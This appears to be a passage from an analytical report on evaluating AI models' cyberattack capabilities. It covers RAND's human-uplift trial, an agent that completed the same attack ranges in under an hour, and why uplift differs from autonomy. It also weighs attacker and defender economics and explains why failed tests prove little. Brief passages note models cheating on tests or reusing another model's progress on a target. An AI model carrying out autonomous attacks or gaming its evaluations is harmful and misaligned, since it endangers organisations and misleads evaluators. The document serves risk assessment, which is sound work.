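The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, including some in cybersecurity, but none were expert attackers. RAND gave half of them access to AI and had the other half, the control groups, work without it. Those with access used the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots. Participants had up to eight hours to work on three simulated attacks, each a complete chain of tasks. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

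Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot taught people enough of the basics, or gave them enough confidence, to get started. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

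AI may have made a difference even though the result was "not significant". If the two skill groups were equal in size and everyone tried the easiest attack, RAND was comparing groups of about 39 people. The margin of error on such a comparison can reach 22 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, so the trial could not have detected a small benefit there. The speed figures include only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker participants to finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, in which case the figures understate the time saved.

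Even with these reservations, someone who read RAND's results when they came out in late May 2026 could reasonably have concluded that AI would not turn an ordinary person into a capable attacker, but four weeks later that conclusion no longer held.

### Why uplift and autonomy can come apart

In a follow-up published in June, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. Anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that people with a chatbot had failed to complete in eight hours.

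Two things had changed, since the models were newer and they now worked as agents. RAND didn't test the older models as agents or the newer ones as chatbots, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. But they do show why a low score for uplift is compatible with a high one for autonomy. The two measure different things:

uplift = P(person succeeds with AI) − P(same person succeeds without AI)

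autonomy = P(AI succeeds without a person)

With a chatbot, the person has to know what to ask, carry out the answer and notice when something has gone wrong. Even a very knowledgeable model may be of little help to someone who can't do these things. An agent doesn't depend on the person having these skills.

An agent that completes a certain attack 90% of the time by itself can help some users much more than others. A novice who would succeed 2% of the time can gain 88 percentage points by handing the job over. An expert who already succeeds 95% of the time gains nothing in reliability, though the agent may save a week of work. Another novice, who doesn't trust the agent and insists on approving steps without understanding them, might gain very little.

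A test result can also understate the danger when a model that never finishes an attack alone saves an expert hours on the tedious parts. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it. This seems to contradict RAND, whose larger estimates were for novices. However, the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Perhaps beginners benefit when a chatbot explains the basics but struggle to supervise an agent on a task they don't understand.

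According to Zorz, AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. The models' success without human help suggests that unskilled attackers could gain a lot from them. A professional criminal may gain little in skill. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the tools in current AI-assisted attacks offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The improvement is in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

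Scale alone can matter a great deal, and a success rate per attempt doesn't capture it. If Marlow faces *N* independent attacks a year, each with probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If skilled people attack Marlow twice in a year, and each attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, the risk of a successful attack that year is about 10%. If a cheap agent that is less capable than those people attacks twenty times, with a 3% chance each time, the risk is 46%. Marlow was probably safe until now because it wasn't worth a skilled attacker's time, and cyber ranges can't measure how quickly that protection is disappearing.

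### What defenders gain

Better AI would not necessarily lead to more successful attacks if defenders gained as much from the same models. The UK government trial is encouraging because a search across nine organisations cost only £13,000. But the teams also learned that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them, and that each real flaw remains until someone fixes it.

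Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. In Martin's account of the argument, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas a defensive measure often has no obvious sign of success. Mistakes also do defenders more harm. If an attacker's agent makes an error, the attacker can try again, but if Marlow's agent blocks the wrong connection, the warehouse can't ship its fish. Someone therefore has to approve a defensive agent's actions and take responsibility for them, which slows the defence to human speed.

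Cost could also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that if the best AI remains expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it for everything they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate on one part.

That argument is stronger for a company's own configuration than for the software it buys, because the software's maker can pay for one search for all its customers. This is already happening on a large scale. According to Martin, the NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Software makers can also get restricted models before most criminals do. But these fixes help only the companies that install them.

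So the premise that attackers gain more is plausible for organisations that are slow to update their software and have nobody watching their networks, but much less certain for a large software maker or a bank with its own security staff. Tests in which a model attacks a passive network can't help settle this.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Passing a fair test shows that a model can do the task, but a model with that ability can still fail because it runs out of tokens, has a poor scaffold, misreads the instructions, refuses, or is unlucky.

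Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then ran ARTEMIS again with hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once. It had mostly failed to notice where to look, and could do the rest once it had a hint. An attacker with some experience might provide such hints.

A model can also get stuck before it reaches the part of the test that matters. AISI found this when Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that a newer version of the model completed a month later.

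A numerical example shows why a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If it can, the testers' set-up will reveal this 60% of the time. If it can't, it will still pass 1% of the time because of an error in the test. After a pass, the analyst should be 98% confident that the model can do the task. After a failure, the analyst should still think there is a 29% chance that it can.

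Repeating the test reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, and an attacker with a 30% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten tries 97% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need nearly 370 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the scaffold and token budget they used.

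A pass can also be misleading, because the model may have cheated or seen the solution in training, or the testers may have made a mistake. AISI, for example, gave the Astra models more initial access than it intended. In RAND's follow-up, one model used progress that a different model had left on the target. Testers can look for these problems in the record of a successful run, but the record of a failed run doesn't show everything the model might have achieved with a different scaffold.

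Passing a test is evidence only of the model's ability. The danger to real organisations also depends on whether attackers can get the model, whether they need it, and what defenders will do.

### Questions for the next headline

- How many attempts did the testers make, and on how many different targets?
- Did someone plant a way in, and did the model start outside the network or inside it?
- Was anybody defending, and what happened when the model set off an alarm?
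- Were the safeguards off, and who can use the model in that state today?
- How well would the same attackers have done without it?
- Can defenders use the model too, and how long will they take to repair what it finds?
- If the model failed, would more tokens, a better scaffold or a hint have changed the result?
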